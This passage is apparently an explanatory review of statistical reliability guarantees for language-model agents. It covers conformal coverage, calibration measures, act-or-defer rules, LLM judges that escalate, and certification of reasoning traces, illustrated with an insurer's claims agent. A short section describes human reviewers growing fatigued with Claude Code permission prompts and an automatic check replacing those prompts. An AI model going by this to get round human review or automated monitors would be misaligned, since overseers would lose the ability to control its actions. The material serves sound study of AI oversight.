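E[f(X) · 1{the list contains a right answer}] / E[f(X)] ≥ 1 − α.

If the features mark which group a question belongs to, this is the group guarantee described above. If they are difficulty and its square, the guarantee covers some shifts in the mix of questions, such as towards harder ones, but it doesn't cover each level of difficulty separately.

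In simulated data with a 90% target, a single threshold achieved 90.2% coverage overall but only 57.4% in the worst of ten difficulty groups. The adjustable threshold raised worst-group coverage to 88.7%, with slightly shorter lists. The table shows results for school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Ye and colleagues sampled five answers per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and aimed for 95% coverage.

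| Method | Overall coverage | Coverage in worst of five difficulty groups | Average answers per list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 95.1% | 79.9% | 4.73 |
| Adjustable threshold without conformal correction | 94.9% | 88.5% | 4.01 |
| Adjustable threshold with conformal correction | 94.8% | 88.5% | 2.35 |
| One best-scoring answer | 96.4% | 86.5% | 1.00 |

The adjustable threshold helped the hardest problems much more than a single threshold did. But the conformal correction, which provides the guarantee, didn't raise the worst group's coverage any further, and returning only the best-scoring answer did almost as well. The worst group's coverage also stayed below 95%, which is consistent with the guarantee because the guarantee doesn't apply to each difficulty group separately. On TriviaQA, the basic version of the method, which cuts the list off after the best accepted answer, achieved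 only 76.2% overall coverage against a target of 80%.

Ye and colleagues also offer a version whose certificate holds with high probability over the choice of calibration set. They call this "conditional coverage" too, but it is conditional on the calibration set and still averaged over all questions. The certificate also requires assumptions beyond exchangeability, including that the distribution of scores for a given question is smooth.

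### Limiting how unevenly the misses can fall

Lee and Ren treat the miss rate as a function that can vary from case to case, and they limit its overall size. Limiting its average gives the ordinary guarantee, while limiting its maximum would give the conditional guarantee, which is impossible. The L^k norms fall between the two and give more weight to high miss rates as k increases.

Even k = 2 is hard to achieve for individual cases, because each case comes with only one outcome. Lee and Ren therefore use neighbourhoods of similar cases. If m is the miss rate in a randomly chosen neighbourhood, their target is

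(E[m^k])^(1/k) ≤ α.

For k = 2, the tester draws random neighbourhoods and assigns two calibration cases to each. Two independent cases from a neighbourhood are both misses with probability m², so the tester can estimate the average of m² by counting double misses, weighted by how well the cases fit the neighbourhood. The tester then chooses the smallest threshold at which this estimate, plus a small correction, is at most α².

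The probability that a neighbourhood has a miss rate of ε or more is therefore at most (α/ε)^k. With α = 10% and k = 2, a random neighbourhood has at least 80% coverage with a probability of at least 75%. With k = 3, that probability is at least 87.5%.

For the insurer, with α = 5%, the average guarantee would allow the ranges to miss on every urgent claim, whichever calibration set it drew. With k = 2, this could happen for at most one calibration set in eight, but only if the neighbourhoods around urgent claims contain no other claims. If the insurer measures similarity by the amount claimed, each neighbourhood will mix urgent and ordinary claims, and accurate ranges for the ordinary claims will offset the misses on urgent ones. Lee and Ren tested the method on simulations and a dataset about abalone, a shellfish, so nobody yet knows how well it would work for language model agents.

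### What makes a confidence score useful?

To judge whether a single decision is right, people usually look at the agent's own confidence score. Three measures are common for evaluating these scores. As before, c is the stated confidence, and y is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one.

Expected calibration error measures how far stated confidence is from actual accuracy. The tester sorts decisions into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences with weights for the size of the bins:

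ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |ȳ_b − c̄_b|.

The result depends partly on how many bins the tester uses and where their edges are.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

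The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², so lower is better. It reflects both calibration and discrimination. An agent can't improve its expected Brier score by stating a confidence other than the one it has.

With the earlier mix of claims, the agent gets 891 of 900 routine claims and 69 of 100 complicated ones right in a day, which leaves 40 errors. The table shows the three measures for different ways of attaching confidence to these decisions.

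| Confidence on routine claims | Confidence on complicated claims | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 96% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.038 |
| 99% | 69% | 0 | 0.85 | 0.030 |
| 70% | 40% | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.114 |

Suppose an adjuster checks the 100 claims with the lowest confidence. If the agent reports 96% for everything, the adjuster must pick at random and will find about four of the 40 errors, even though the calibration is perfect. If the agent reports 69% for the complicated claims and 99% for the rest, the adjuster will check the complicated ones and find 31 errors. Reporting 40% and 70% instead would be badly calibrated, but the adjuster would find the same 31 errors because only the order of the confidences determines which claims are checked.

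The Brier score differs little between the useless scores (0.038) and the useful ones (0.030). Murphy showed in 1973 that it equals a calibration penalty plus a base-rate term, minus a reward for separating easy cases from hard ones. For the confidences of 99% and 69%, this is 0 + 0.0384 − 0.0081 = 0.0303. The base-rate term depends only on accuracy and is small at 96% accuracy, and the reward can't exceed it. An agent can therefore have a very good Brier score mainly because it is usually right.

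Calibration is also an average guarantee, over all the decisions that received the same confidence. An agent that reports 96% for every claim could be calibrated even if its 40 errors included all 20 urgent claims. A confidence score helps the family whose house burned down only if it is low when the agent gets their claim wrong.

### Better calibration, but little progress on consistency

Rabanser and colleagues ran the broadest test of these properties in agents. They evaluated 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. They also worked on 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers and can change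 bookings or issue refunds. Rabanser and colleagues excluded the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them.

Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. Rabanser and colleagues also reworded instructions, changed data formats and simulated faults, such as failed logins, with a probability of 20%. From these runs they calculated twelve metrics, all scaled so that 1 is best.

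| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs on a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Types of action | How similar the mix of actions is between runs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | How similar the sequence of actions is between runs |
| Consistency | Resources | How stable cost, time and number of calls are |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with failing tools, relative to normal accuracy |
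| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with changed formats and interfaces, relative to normal |
| Robustness | Instructions | Accuracy with reworded instructions, relative to normal |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus expected calibration error |
| Predictability | Discrimination | AUROC |
| Predictability | Brier | 1 minus the Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
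| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of violations |

To measure confidence, Rabanser and colleagues gave the agent the full record of each task after it finished and asked it to rate how correct its work was from 0 to 100. Other methods use a model's internal probabilities or train a separate predictor. They chose self-rating because companies that use these models through a standard interface usually can't see the models' internals.

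Calibration improved noticeably. Older models often gave high ratings to incorrect work, while the ratings of recent models, especially Claude models, were much closer to their actual success rates. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. So on GAIA, models became better at estimating how often they succeed but not at recognising which tasks they had failed. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that failures are easier to recognise on τ-bench because its tasks are more structured and the simulated customer's reactions hint at whether the agent got it right.

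Outcome consistency stayed low in all the models. Each task's score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Suppose one agent always fails on the same 4% of insurance claims and another has a 4% chance of failing on any claim. Both are 96% accurate, but the first scores 1 and the second averages about 0.88. The insurer can more easily find and fix a stable set of failures, but consistency alone is not enough, since an agent that wrongly refuses the same urgent claims every time also scores 1.

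Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose similar types of action from run to run, but in a different order. Most agents handled faults and format changes well, but some lost accuracy when the instructions were reworded. The newest models broke fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violation in all models was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which would also matter to an insurer.

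Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only a little over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and it measures predictability only by the Brier metric. This makes the score depend on accuracy more than they intend. An agent that always states its average accuracy as its confidence would get a predictability score of 0.75 if it were right half the time and 0.96 if it were right 96% of the time, although in both cases its confidence would be useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

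They acknowledge several limitations. Their two benchmarks cover few of the tasks agents do, and they ran each with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. A language model judged the safety violations and could have made mistakes. The choice of metrics and weights is partly subjective, and the overall score leaves out safety so that an average can't hide rare disasters. Using temperature 0 may also have made the agents look more reliable than they would be at settings that maximise accuracy. The discrimination results on τ-bench need particular caution, because an agent that solves 80% of 26 tasks leaves only about five failed tasks to compare with the successful ones.

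### Is an agent's confidence better than counting its steps?

Lin and colleagues asked agents to estimate their probability of eventual success at every step of a task, while there might still be time to intervene. As a baseline, the researchers predicted success using only the number of steps taken so far.

In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024, attempted 300 HotpotQA questions, which require combining information from several Wikipedia articles. It had up to six steps per question and got 65.7% right. Its forecasts had a calibration error of 0.125 and an AUROC of 0.59. The step count was better calibrated, with an error of 0.046, but slightly worse at separating correct from incorrect answers, with an AUROC of 0.56. Neither difference was statistically significant after Lin and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

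The agent's calibration changed greatly during the task, which the average calibration error did not show. Its forecasts were 17 percentage points too low on average at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth, so it was overconfident late in the task, when a warning would matter most.

Lin and colleagues then gave the same questions to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It answered more of them correctly (71.7%), but its calibration error was twice as large, at 0.248, and it was overconfident at every step. Its forecasts separated successes from failures better than the step count, which was no better than chance here because most runs were short. Rabanser and colleagues also tested this model, but they asked for a rating after the work was done, so the improvement they found in recent models may not extend to forecasts made along the way.

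The agent's confidence did much worse in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has up to 50 steps to complete a chore. Lin and colleagues tested two small open-weight models there, with 512 runs for Qwen3.5-9B and 416 for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Model | Success rate | AUROC of the agent's forecasts | AUROC of the step count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.4% | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.7% | 0.29 | 0.77 |

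The step count worked well because successful runs tended to finish early, while failing ones continued until the steps ran out. Llama's forecasts were worse than chance. They were 30 points too high in the first ten steps and 83 points too high in the last ten, so overconfidence was greatest in the long runs, which usually failed. Both models also gave their first mistaken action a confidence of about 85% on average.

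Lin and colleagues tried to repair the forecasts with isotonic regression, which adjusts confidence to match observed success rates but can't reverse the order of the scores. For Llama, it reduced the calibration error from 0.65 to less than 0.001 by replacing nearly every forecast with 11%, the average success rate across all the steps. The AUROC rose to 0.50 only because nearly all the forecasts were now tied. A developer who reported only the calibration error could present this as a near-perfect result.

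More labelled data did not solve the problem either. On the HotpotQA runs, fitting the adjustment on 25 labelled runs improved calibration about three-quarters of the time, and fitting it on 200 did so almost always, but discrimination was no better than that of the original forecasts, however many runs were used.

These experiments cover three open-weight models and one frontier model on tasks with clear right answers, and only the small models faced long tasks. They leave out methods that train a separate model to predict success from the whole record of a run, which might do better. Stated confidence beat the step count for Gemini but lost to it in ALFWorld. Lin and colleagues therefore do not conclude that stated confidence is generally worthless, and deployers have to measure how well it works on their own cases.

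The insurer could compare the agent's confidence with an equally simple predictor, such as the amount claimed. Its original test is too small for this, because it contains only four wrong decisions and 96 right ones. An AUROC of 0.75, for example, would have a standard error of more than 0.1. To check whether the confidence score works for urgent claims, the insurer would need examples of urgent claims that the agent got wrong.

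## How does a guarantee become a rule for acting or deferring to a person?

Under an act-or-defer rule, the insurer's agent decides a claim when its confidence, or another estimate of its reliability, passes a threshold, and otherwise hands the claim to an adjuster. Machine learning researchers call this selective prediction. To set up the rule, the insurer chooses which estimate to use, runs the agent on labelled claims, counts how many wrong decisions would have got through at each possible threshold, and uses those counts to pick a threshold.

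Suppose the agent reports 99% confidence on routine claims and 69% on complicated ones, as in the earlier example, and the insurer sets the threshold at 90%. The agent then decides the 900 routine claims a day and an adjuster decides the 100 complicated ones, which reduces the agent's errors from 40 a day to 9. This only works if the confidence score discriminates well between claims the agent gets right and claims it gets wrong.

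### Two promises that sound the same

"Wrong actions held below 5%" can refer to the wrong-action rate, which is the share of all claims in which the agent acts and is wrong. It can also refer to the error rate among the claims on which the agent acts. The two are related by

wrong-action rate = share of claims acted on × error rate among actions.

A wrong-action rate of 5% allows 50 wrong actions on a day with 1,000 claims. If the agent acts on every claim, one action in 20 is wrong. If it acts on only 200 claims, the same 50 errors make up a quarter of its actions. A deployer can also lower the wrong-action rate just by having the agent act less often. An agent that acts on 1% of claims and gets all of them wrong has a wrong-action rate of 1%.

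In *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, Bai and Jin (2026) formally define the loss over all cases and the loss per action, and their definitions also cover graded losses, such as the amount overpaid. They recommend limiting the loss over all cases when there is a fixed budget for harm, and the loss per action when only low-risk cases should go to the model. An insurer that sets aside money for the agent's mistakes can use the limit over all cases, but the per-action limit better serves a customer whose claim the agent has just refused.

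### How conformal risk control sets the threshold

Conformal risk control chooses a threshold that limits the average loss over all cases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it as an extension of conformal prediction in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). The loss can be any bounded number that never increases when the rule becomes more cautious. The number of wrong actions meets this condition because raising the threshold can turn actions into deferrals but not the reverse.

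The tester chooses the lowest threshold λ at which

(n / (n + 1)) · R(λ) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where R(λ) is the average loss on the n calibration cases, B is the largest possible loss and α is the limit. If a wrong action counts as 1 and everything else as 0, the left side is just (W + 1)/(n + 1), where W is the number of wrong actions in the calibration set.

With 100 claims and a limit of 5%, W can be at most 4. The insurer's agent made four errors in its test, so it may act on every claim. At a limit of 2%, W can be at most 1, so the threshold has to be high enough to defer three of the four claims the agent got wrong. If the limit is below 1/101, or about 0.99%, the agent must defer every claim, even if it made no errors in the test.

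The proof uses the same shuffling argument as conformal prediction. If the tester could see the new claim's outcome, they could choose the lowest threshold at which the average loss over all 101 claims is at most α. The new claim is equally likely to be any of the 101, so its expected loss at that threshold would also be at most α. The tester can't see the outcome, so the formula uses the maximum loss, B, for the new claim. The resulting threshold is at least as high, and a higher threshold can't increase the loss.

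The method can limit the average overpayment in dollars as well as the number of errors. But with 100 labelled claims and a maximum possible overpayment of $10,000, the worst-case term alone is $10,000/101, or about $99 per claim. The insurer can't guarantee an average overpayment below that, however well the agent does in the test. Like conformal coverage, the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets.

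### Why errors among actions are harder to limit

Raising the confidence threshold can raise the error rate among the actions an agent takes. Suppose the agent acts on its 50 most confident decisions and one is wrong, an error rate of 2%. If that wrong decision is among the ten most confident, a stricter threshold that allows only those ten has an error rate of 10%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their formula can fail for losses that behave like this, with an expected loss arbitrarily close to the maximum.

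The number of actions, which is the denominator of the error rate among actions, also varies with the data. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) identifies this as what makes that error rate harder to certify. According to *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026), the thresholds used in older selective prediction methods do not generally control the error rate among accepted answers without assumptions about the data.

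Several newer methods do better. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two steps. The first shows that a well-behaved loss makes the threshold stable, and the second shows that stability limits the risk. The second step therefore also applies to other stable ways of choosing a threshold. Bai and Jin use e-values, the measure of evidence that Gauthier applied to confidence levels chosen after the fact. For each new claim, they compute a non-negative number E such that the expected value of loss × E is at most 1. If the agent acts only when E is at least 1/α, the loss from acting is never more than α × loss × E, so it averages at most α. To limit the loss per action, they pass the e-values for a batch of claims to a procedure that tests many hypotheses at once.

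The insurer could also use the exact binomial bound, as long as it fixes the threshold before looking at the test results. If the agent acts on 60 of the 100 test claims and gets one wrong, the insurer can be 95% confident that the agent's error rate on the claims it acts on is below 7.7%. To lower that bound to 5%, the insurer would need 59 actions with no errors, or 93 with one.

### A rule based on similar cases

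No useful method can guarantee each individual decision without assumptions, but a developer can assume that similar cases are about equally likely to go right. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) builds an act-or-defer rule on this assumption. Three language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B) answer a multiple-choice question and debate it for up to four rounds, reading each other's answers between rounds. After each round, the system calculates the models' average support for the leading answer and that answer's lead over the runner-up. It then finds earlier debates with similar values for both and checks how often their leading answer was right.

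The system acts as soon as a lower bound on the probability of being right passes the threshold, and defers if this hasn't happened after the last round. The bound is

L = max over k of [ q_k − b_k − √(ln(T·m/δ) / 2k) ],

where q_k is the share of right answers among the k nearest debates. The term b_k allows for the possibility that these neighbours were easier than the current case. The square root, from Hoeffding's inequality, allows for luck in a sample of k. T is the number of rounds, m is the number of neighbourhood sizes the system tries, and δ is the probability that any of the bounds is too high.

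The user chooses a budget β for the wrong-action rate, which the system splits into three parts:

β = δ + α + ε.

δ covers statistical failure, in which an unlucky sample produces a bound that is too high. The residual risk α remains even when the bound is correct, since an answer that is 90% likely to be right is still wrong one time in ten. The representation gap ε covers information from the debate that the two numbers omit. Wang and colleagues set δ to 3% and ε to 2%, so α is the budget minus 5 percentage points. The system acts when L is at least 1 − α.

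The guarantee needs four assumptions:

- The calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable.
- The system computes its answer and the two numbers only from the debate so far.
- The correction b_k is at least as large as the true difference between the neighbours and the current case.
- When the system acts, reading the full debate would not lower the probability of being right by more than ε.

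The first two assumptions are ordinary. Wang and colleagues estimate b_k from data and admit that a finite sample can't guarantee the estimate is large enough, though doubling the estimate reduced automation by only one to three points. To check the representation gap, they gave a second predictor two more numbers, the support for the runner-up and a measure of how spread out the support is. The numbers the system already has largely determine both, so this check would miss most of what could go wrong. If three models all overlook a forged receipt, their debate looks just like one about a genuine receipt. The probability that either of these two assumptions fails adds to β.

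### Budgets larger than the error rate

Wang and colleagues tested the rule on six benchmarks. The table compares each budget with the models' error rate if they always answered after the fourth round.

| Benchmark | Error if always acting | Budget | Share acted on | Accuracy when acting | Wrong-action rate | Budget used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 24% | 31% | 27.9% | 88.9% | 3.2% | 10% |
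| MMLU-Pro | 16% | 38% | 71.1% | 93.9% | 4.4% | 12% |
| ARC-Challenge | 5% | 22% | 75.5% | 97.1% | 2.3% | 11% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 8% | 33% | 84.4% | 96.4% | 3.0% | 9% |
| GPQA | 28% | 77% | 53.3% | 82.5% | 9.4% | 12% |
| MuSR | 34% | 76% | 9.0% | 70.3% | 2.7% | 4% |

All six error budgets are larger than the error rate of a system that never defers, so such a system would have met them all. On MMLU-Pro, a budget of 38% lets the system act when its estimated chance of being right is at least 67%. Wang and colleagues say the budgets for GPQA and MuSR reflect too little data and should not be used in deployment.

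The paper presents low use of the budget as its main evidence of safety, but its tuning procedure selected for low use. For each benchmark, the procedure tried 20 budgets on the training data and kept the one that allowed the most automation while using at most 10% of the budget. It is therefore unsurprising that the system used about 10% on the test data.

A plain confidence threshold did just as well as the new rule once Wang and colleagues tuned it to act equally often. On the four larger benchmarks, the threshold's accuracy was within half a point of the new rule's, and a trained predictor's was within 1.6 points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and say the advantage of their method is that it turns a declared budget into a rule before deployment, without a search for each task. However, they also search over 20 budgets for each task.

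The results with a fixed error budget are more informative. With a budget of 15%, the system acted on 29.8% of MMLU-Pro questions with 98.0% accuracy and on 74.9% of BIG-Bench Hard with 98.5% accuracy, and it deferred every question on the other four benchmarks. An ordinary tuned threshold stayed within the same budget while automating far more of MMLU-Pro. It acted on 97.3% of the questions and was wrong on 14.5% of all questions. A user who can tolerate a 15% error rate would prefer the ordinary threshold, and a user who wants far fewer errors would set a smaller budget.

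### What the settings can certify

A smaller budget makes the system defer everything, because the bound can't get high enough. With four rounds, three neighbourhood sizes and δ = 0.03, the logarithm is ln(400), or about 6. The largest neighbourhood contains 512 debates, so the square root is 0.076. Even if all 512 neighbours were right and b_k were zero, the bound would be only 92.4%.

This fits Wang and colleagues' observation that the system never acted when the threshold was 93% or 95%. It also means that, at these settings, the system will never act with a wrong-action budget below about 12.7%. With a budget of 5%, it would send all 1,000 claims a day to adjusters, even though the insurer's agent errs on 4% of claims without any such rule.

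To certify 99% with the same formula, the system would need about 30,000 neighbours, all of them correct. An exact binomial bound would need only about 600, also with no errors, and would reach 98.8% with 512. These figures leave out the correction for differences between neighbours, which grows as the system has to look further away to find them.

The insurer's 100 claims are too few for even the smallest neighbourhood, which has 128 debates. On MMLU-Pro, at a budget of 15%, cutting the calibration data from 5,319 questions to 1,329 reduced the share acted on from 26.8% to 0.1%.

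Some of the reported details don't fit the stated method. Wang and colleagues give a median square-root term of 0.05 for MMLU-Pro, although the term can't be below 0.076 with 512 neighbours. They also define a model's support for an answer as its vote, so three models could produce only three different states. Acting when all three agree would then be the same as acting above 90% support, yet they report that the unanimity rule acted on 94.5% of MMLU-Pro and the 90% rule on 69.8%. The experiments presumably used more detailed probabilities than votes.

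The rule can also do badly on particular subjects. With the shared budget, the system's accuracy when it acted ranged from 91.5% to 96.8% across the subjects in MMLU-Pro. When Wang and colleagues set a separate budget from each subject's error rate, law's budget was 80%. The system then acted on 74% of the law questions and got more than a quarter of those wrong.

### Robots that ask for help

An earlier system, KnowNo, used the length of a conformal list to decide when to ask a person. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for robots that follow instructions in everyday language, such as "place the bowl in the microwave". If there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, the instruction is ambiguous and one reading is dangerous. A language model, Google's PaLM 2, suggested four next steps, and the system added a fifth option for "none of these". Conformal prediction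 then removed the unlikely options. If one option remained, the robot carried it out, and if several remained, it asked a person to choose.

If the person's help is always correct, the plan can fail only when the list doesn't contain a correct option, so 85% coverage gives an 85% success rate. Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 scenarios and adjusted the threshold so the guarantee would hold for 99% of calibration sets. The table shows two tests with real robots.

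| Task | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with help | Completed without any help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen tasks with a mobile robot | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% | 51% |
| Sorting food on a table, in several steps | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% | 38% |

The last column is for a robot that never asks for help. KnowNo met both targets for planning, but its robot completed only 76% of its tasks in the kitchen because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the plan it chooses. An insurance agent could choose the right payment and then send it to the wrong account.

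The target also applies to all trials, including those in which a person chose. In the kitchen, the robot acted alone in 33% of trials. It could fail in almost half of those and the overall failure rate could still be 15%, so meeting the target is little evidence that the robot decides well on its own. A weaker model can meet the target by asking for help more often. In a test without a physical robot, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 also produced the right plan 87% of the time, but needed help in 86% of cases.

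### Judges that can decline to judge

Developers often use language models to judge which of several answers people would prefer, and these judges can also defer. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) had a cheap model compare two answers and pass the pair to a stronger model when it wasn't confident enough. On a set of chatbot conversations where GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement with people, this method guaranteed more than 80% agreement while deciding almost 80% of the cases.

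*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends this to choices among 5, 10 or 20 answers. With that many options, the judge divides its confidence among many answers, and high confidence no longer reliably means it is right. The method uses conformal prediction to make a shortlist that, 90% of the time, contains the answer people prefer. The judge then picks its top answer from the shortlist if that answer's lead is large enough, and otherwise abstains or escalates. To set the required lead, the tester starts with the strictest threshold and lowers it gradually, stopping before the exact binomial bound on the error rate within the shortlist exceeds 10%. Multiplying the 90% for the shortlist by the 90% for the choice within it gives a target of 81% agreement.

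When OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B had to choose among ten answers in every case, it agreed with people 54% to 60% of the time. With the shortlist, it decided 64% to 72% of cases and agreed with people on 88% to 90% of those. Li and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data. At least 95% of the splits met the target, compared with 72% to 79% for the same method without a shortlist. That comparison is doubtful because their figures for one dataset conflict. They report that agreement without a shortlist averaged 86% across the splits, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Fewer than one split in ten could then have fallen below 81%, whatever the distribution, yet they report that about one in five did.

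The 81% guarantee also depends on an assumption that conformal prediction doesn't guarantee. The shortlist contains the preferred answer in 90% of all cases, but not necessarily in 90% of the cases the judge decides. If the judge decides 70% of cases, and these include every case where the shortlist misses the preferred answer, the guarantee drops to about 77%. Li and colleagues assume that shortlists are more likely to contain the preferred answer as the judge's lead grows, and their data support this.

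Li and colleagues also tried a chain of three judges, from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3-70B to GPT-OSS-120B. The chain decided 81% of the cases and met the target in 94% of splits. The largest model made 29% of those decisions. They count this as running it on fewer than 30% of cases, but it also ran on the 19% that no judge decided, so it ran on about 42% of all cases.

### What if the reviewer is wrong too?

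A wrong-action rate counts every deferred claim as harmless. In practice the adjuster will get some of them wrong, so the error rate of the whole process is

wrong-action rate + share deferred × reviewer's error rate on deferred cases.

The insurer's agent makes 9 errors a day on routine claims and defers the 100 complicated ones to an adjuster. If the adjuster errs on 10% of the deferred claims, there are 19 errors a day, less than half of the 40 without deferral. If the adjuster accepts whatever the agent proposes, 31 of the 100 are wrong and the total is 40 again. Deferral also requires enough staff. At 20 minutes per claim, reviewing 100 claims takes 33 hours, which is more than four people can work in a normal day.

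Radiologists often followed wrong suggestions that were labelled as coming from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated, so the figures may not carry over to a real product, but its 30% error rate on the later mammograms is close to the 31% of complicated claims that the insurer's agent gets wrong.

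*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar result from a simulated diagnosis task with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them much more accurate, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. Showing the AI's reasons didn't reliably help and sometimes increased trust in wrong recommendations. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work, and people who liked AI also corrected fewer.

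Reviewers can also stop paying attention when they have to approve too much. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission before most actions by default. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how users stop looking closely at what they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of requests, though this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced the permission requests with an automatic check as the default for most subscribers.

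A test with dangerous commands is better evidence. According to the website Hyrax, human testers in Anthropic's study stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%, while the automatic check stopped 89%. The testers stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. These are Anthropic's own data, and they support a change it wanted to make. Users also rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they seem to read a plan more carefully than a single command.

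An act-or-defer rule should reduce this kind of fatigue, because it sends people fewer cases and a larger share of them need correcting. That may not be enough, since the radiologists followed wrong suggestions even though these were common. The insurer could hide the agent's proposal until the adjuster has decided, which prevents the adjuster from simply accepting it but makes each claim take longer. It could also mix claims with known answers into the queue to measure how often its adjusters are wrong. The insurer would have to check a random sample of final decisions, including those made by people, to bound the error rate of the whole process.

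## What is left of a guarantee after many steps and many decisions?

Suppose the insurer's agent takes ten steps to decide a claim, from reading the form to calculating the payment, and gets each step right 99% of the time. If one wrong step spoils the decision and the steps fail independently, the agent decides 90.4% of claims correctly (0.99^10). That leaves almost 100 wrong decisions a day.

### When one wrong step spoils the decision

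If the insurer doesn't know whether the steps fail independently, it can only add up their failure probabilities, a method called the union bound. If each of ten steps fails 1% of the time, at least 90% of claims come out right. The estimate that assumes independence is only slightly higher, at 90.4%. For 100 steps, that estimate is 36.6%, but the minimum from the union bound is zero.

Failures with a shared cause usually make the result better than independence predicts, because they fall on the same claims. Suppose one claim in ten has barely legible documents, and the agent gets each step right 90% of the time on those claims and always on the rest. Its average accuracy per step is still 99%. Over ten steps, it decides 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9^10, or 93.5%, of claims correctly.

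Shared causes of error do harm when one component is supposed to catch another's mistakes. If two checkers each independently miss 10% of the agent's wrong decisions, only 1% get past both. If both misread the same smudged receipts, up to 10% can get past them.

An agent can also do better than 90.4% by correcting its own mistakes. If it fixes half of its wrong steps before they affect anything else, each step is effectively 99.5% reliable and the whole decision 95.1%. This works only if the agent notices the mistake and the step can be undone. The agent can reread a policy, but it may not be able to get a payment back. The small models that Lin and colleagues tested gave their first mistaken action a confidence of about 85%, which would have been little reason to go back and check it.

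An insurer that wants a certificate for the whole decision should test whole decisions. To be 95% confident that ten step certificates are all true, it needs 99.5% confidence in each, and certifying a step as 99% reliable at that level takes 528 claims with no error at that step. The union bound then gives at least 90% reliability for the whole decision. Testing 29 whole claims and finding no wrong decisions would support the same 90% with the same 95% confidence. Testing the steps separately is useful for finding where the agent fails.

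### Certifying the part before the first mistake

When an agent makes a mistake late in its work, the earlier steps may still be usable. In *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026) present CROP, a method for keeping those steps with a guarantee. CROP works on a reasoning trace, the written steps by which a language model reaches an answer. A separate program, the verifier, scores each step, giving higher scores to steps that are more likely to be wrong. CROP keeps every step before the first one whose score exceeds a threshold and sends the rest for review or repair.

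In one of their examples, someone has 30 fire, 20 grass and 40 water Pokémon cards, loses 8 water cards and buys 14 grass cards. The question is what percentage of the cards are now water cards. The model correctly calculated that there were 90 cards at first and that 32 water cards were left. It then gave the new total as 104, without subtracting the 8 lost cards. The verifier scored that step 0.473, above the threshold of 0.156, so CROP kept only the first two steps. A repair attempt then reached the right answer, 33%.

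To set the threshold, the tester needs traces in which someone has marked every step right or wrong. CROP then applies conformal risk control, counting a trace as a failure if the kept part contains an error. This works because raising the threshold can only lengthen the kept part, so it never removes an error. The steps within a trace can depend on each other in any way, because only whole traces have to be exchangeable.

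The guarantee holds even if the verifier's scores are inaccurate. On a set of arithmetic problems, the threshold was 0.995, and CROP kept correct steps that the verifier had scored above 0.9. But CROP keeps fewer steps when the verifier is poor, and one false alarm near the start is enough to make it discard nearly all of them. This may be why, on some datasets, CROP kept fewer steps with a verifier that had a higher AUROC.

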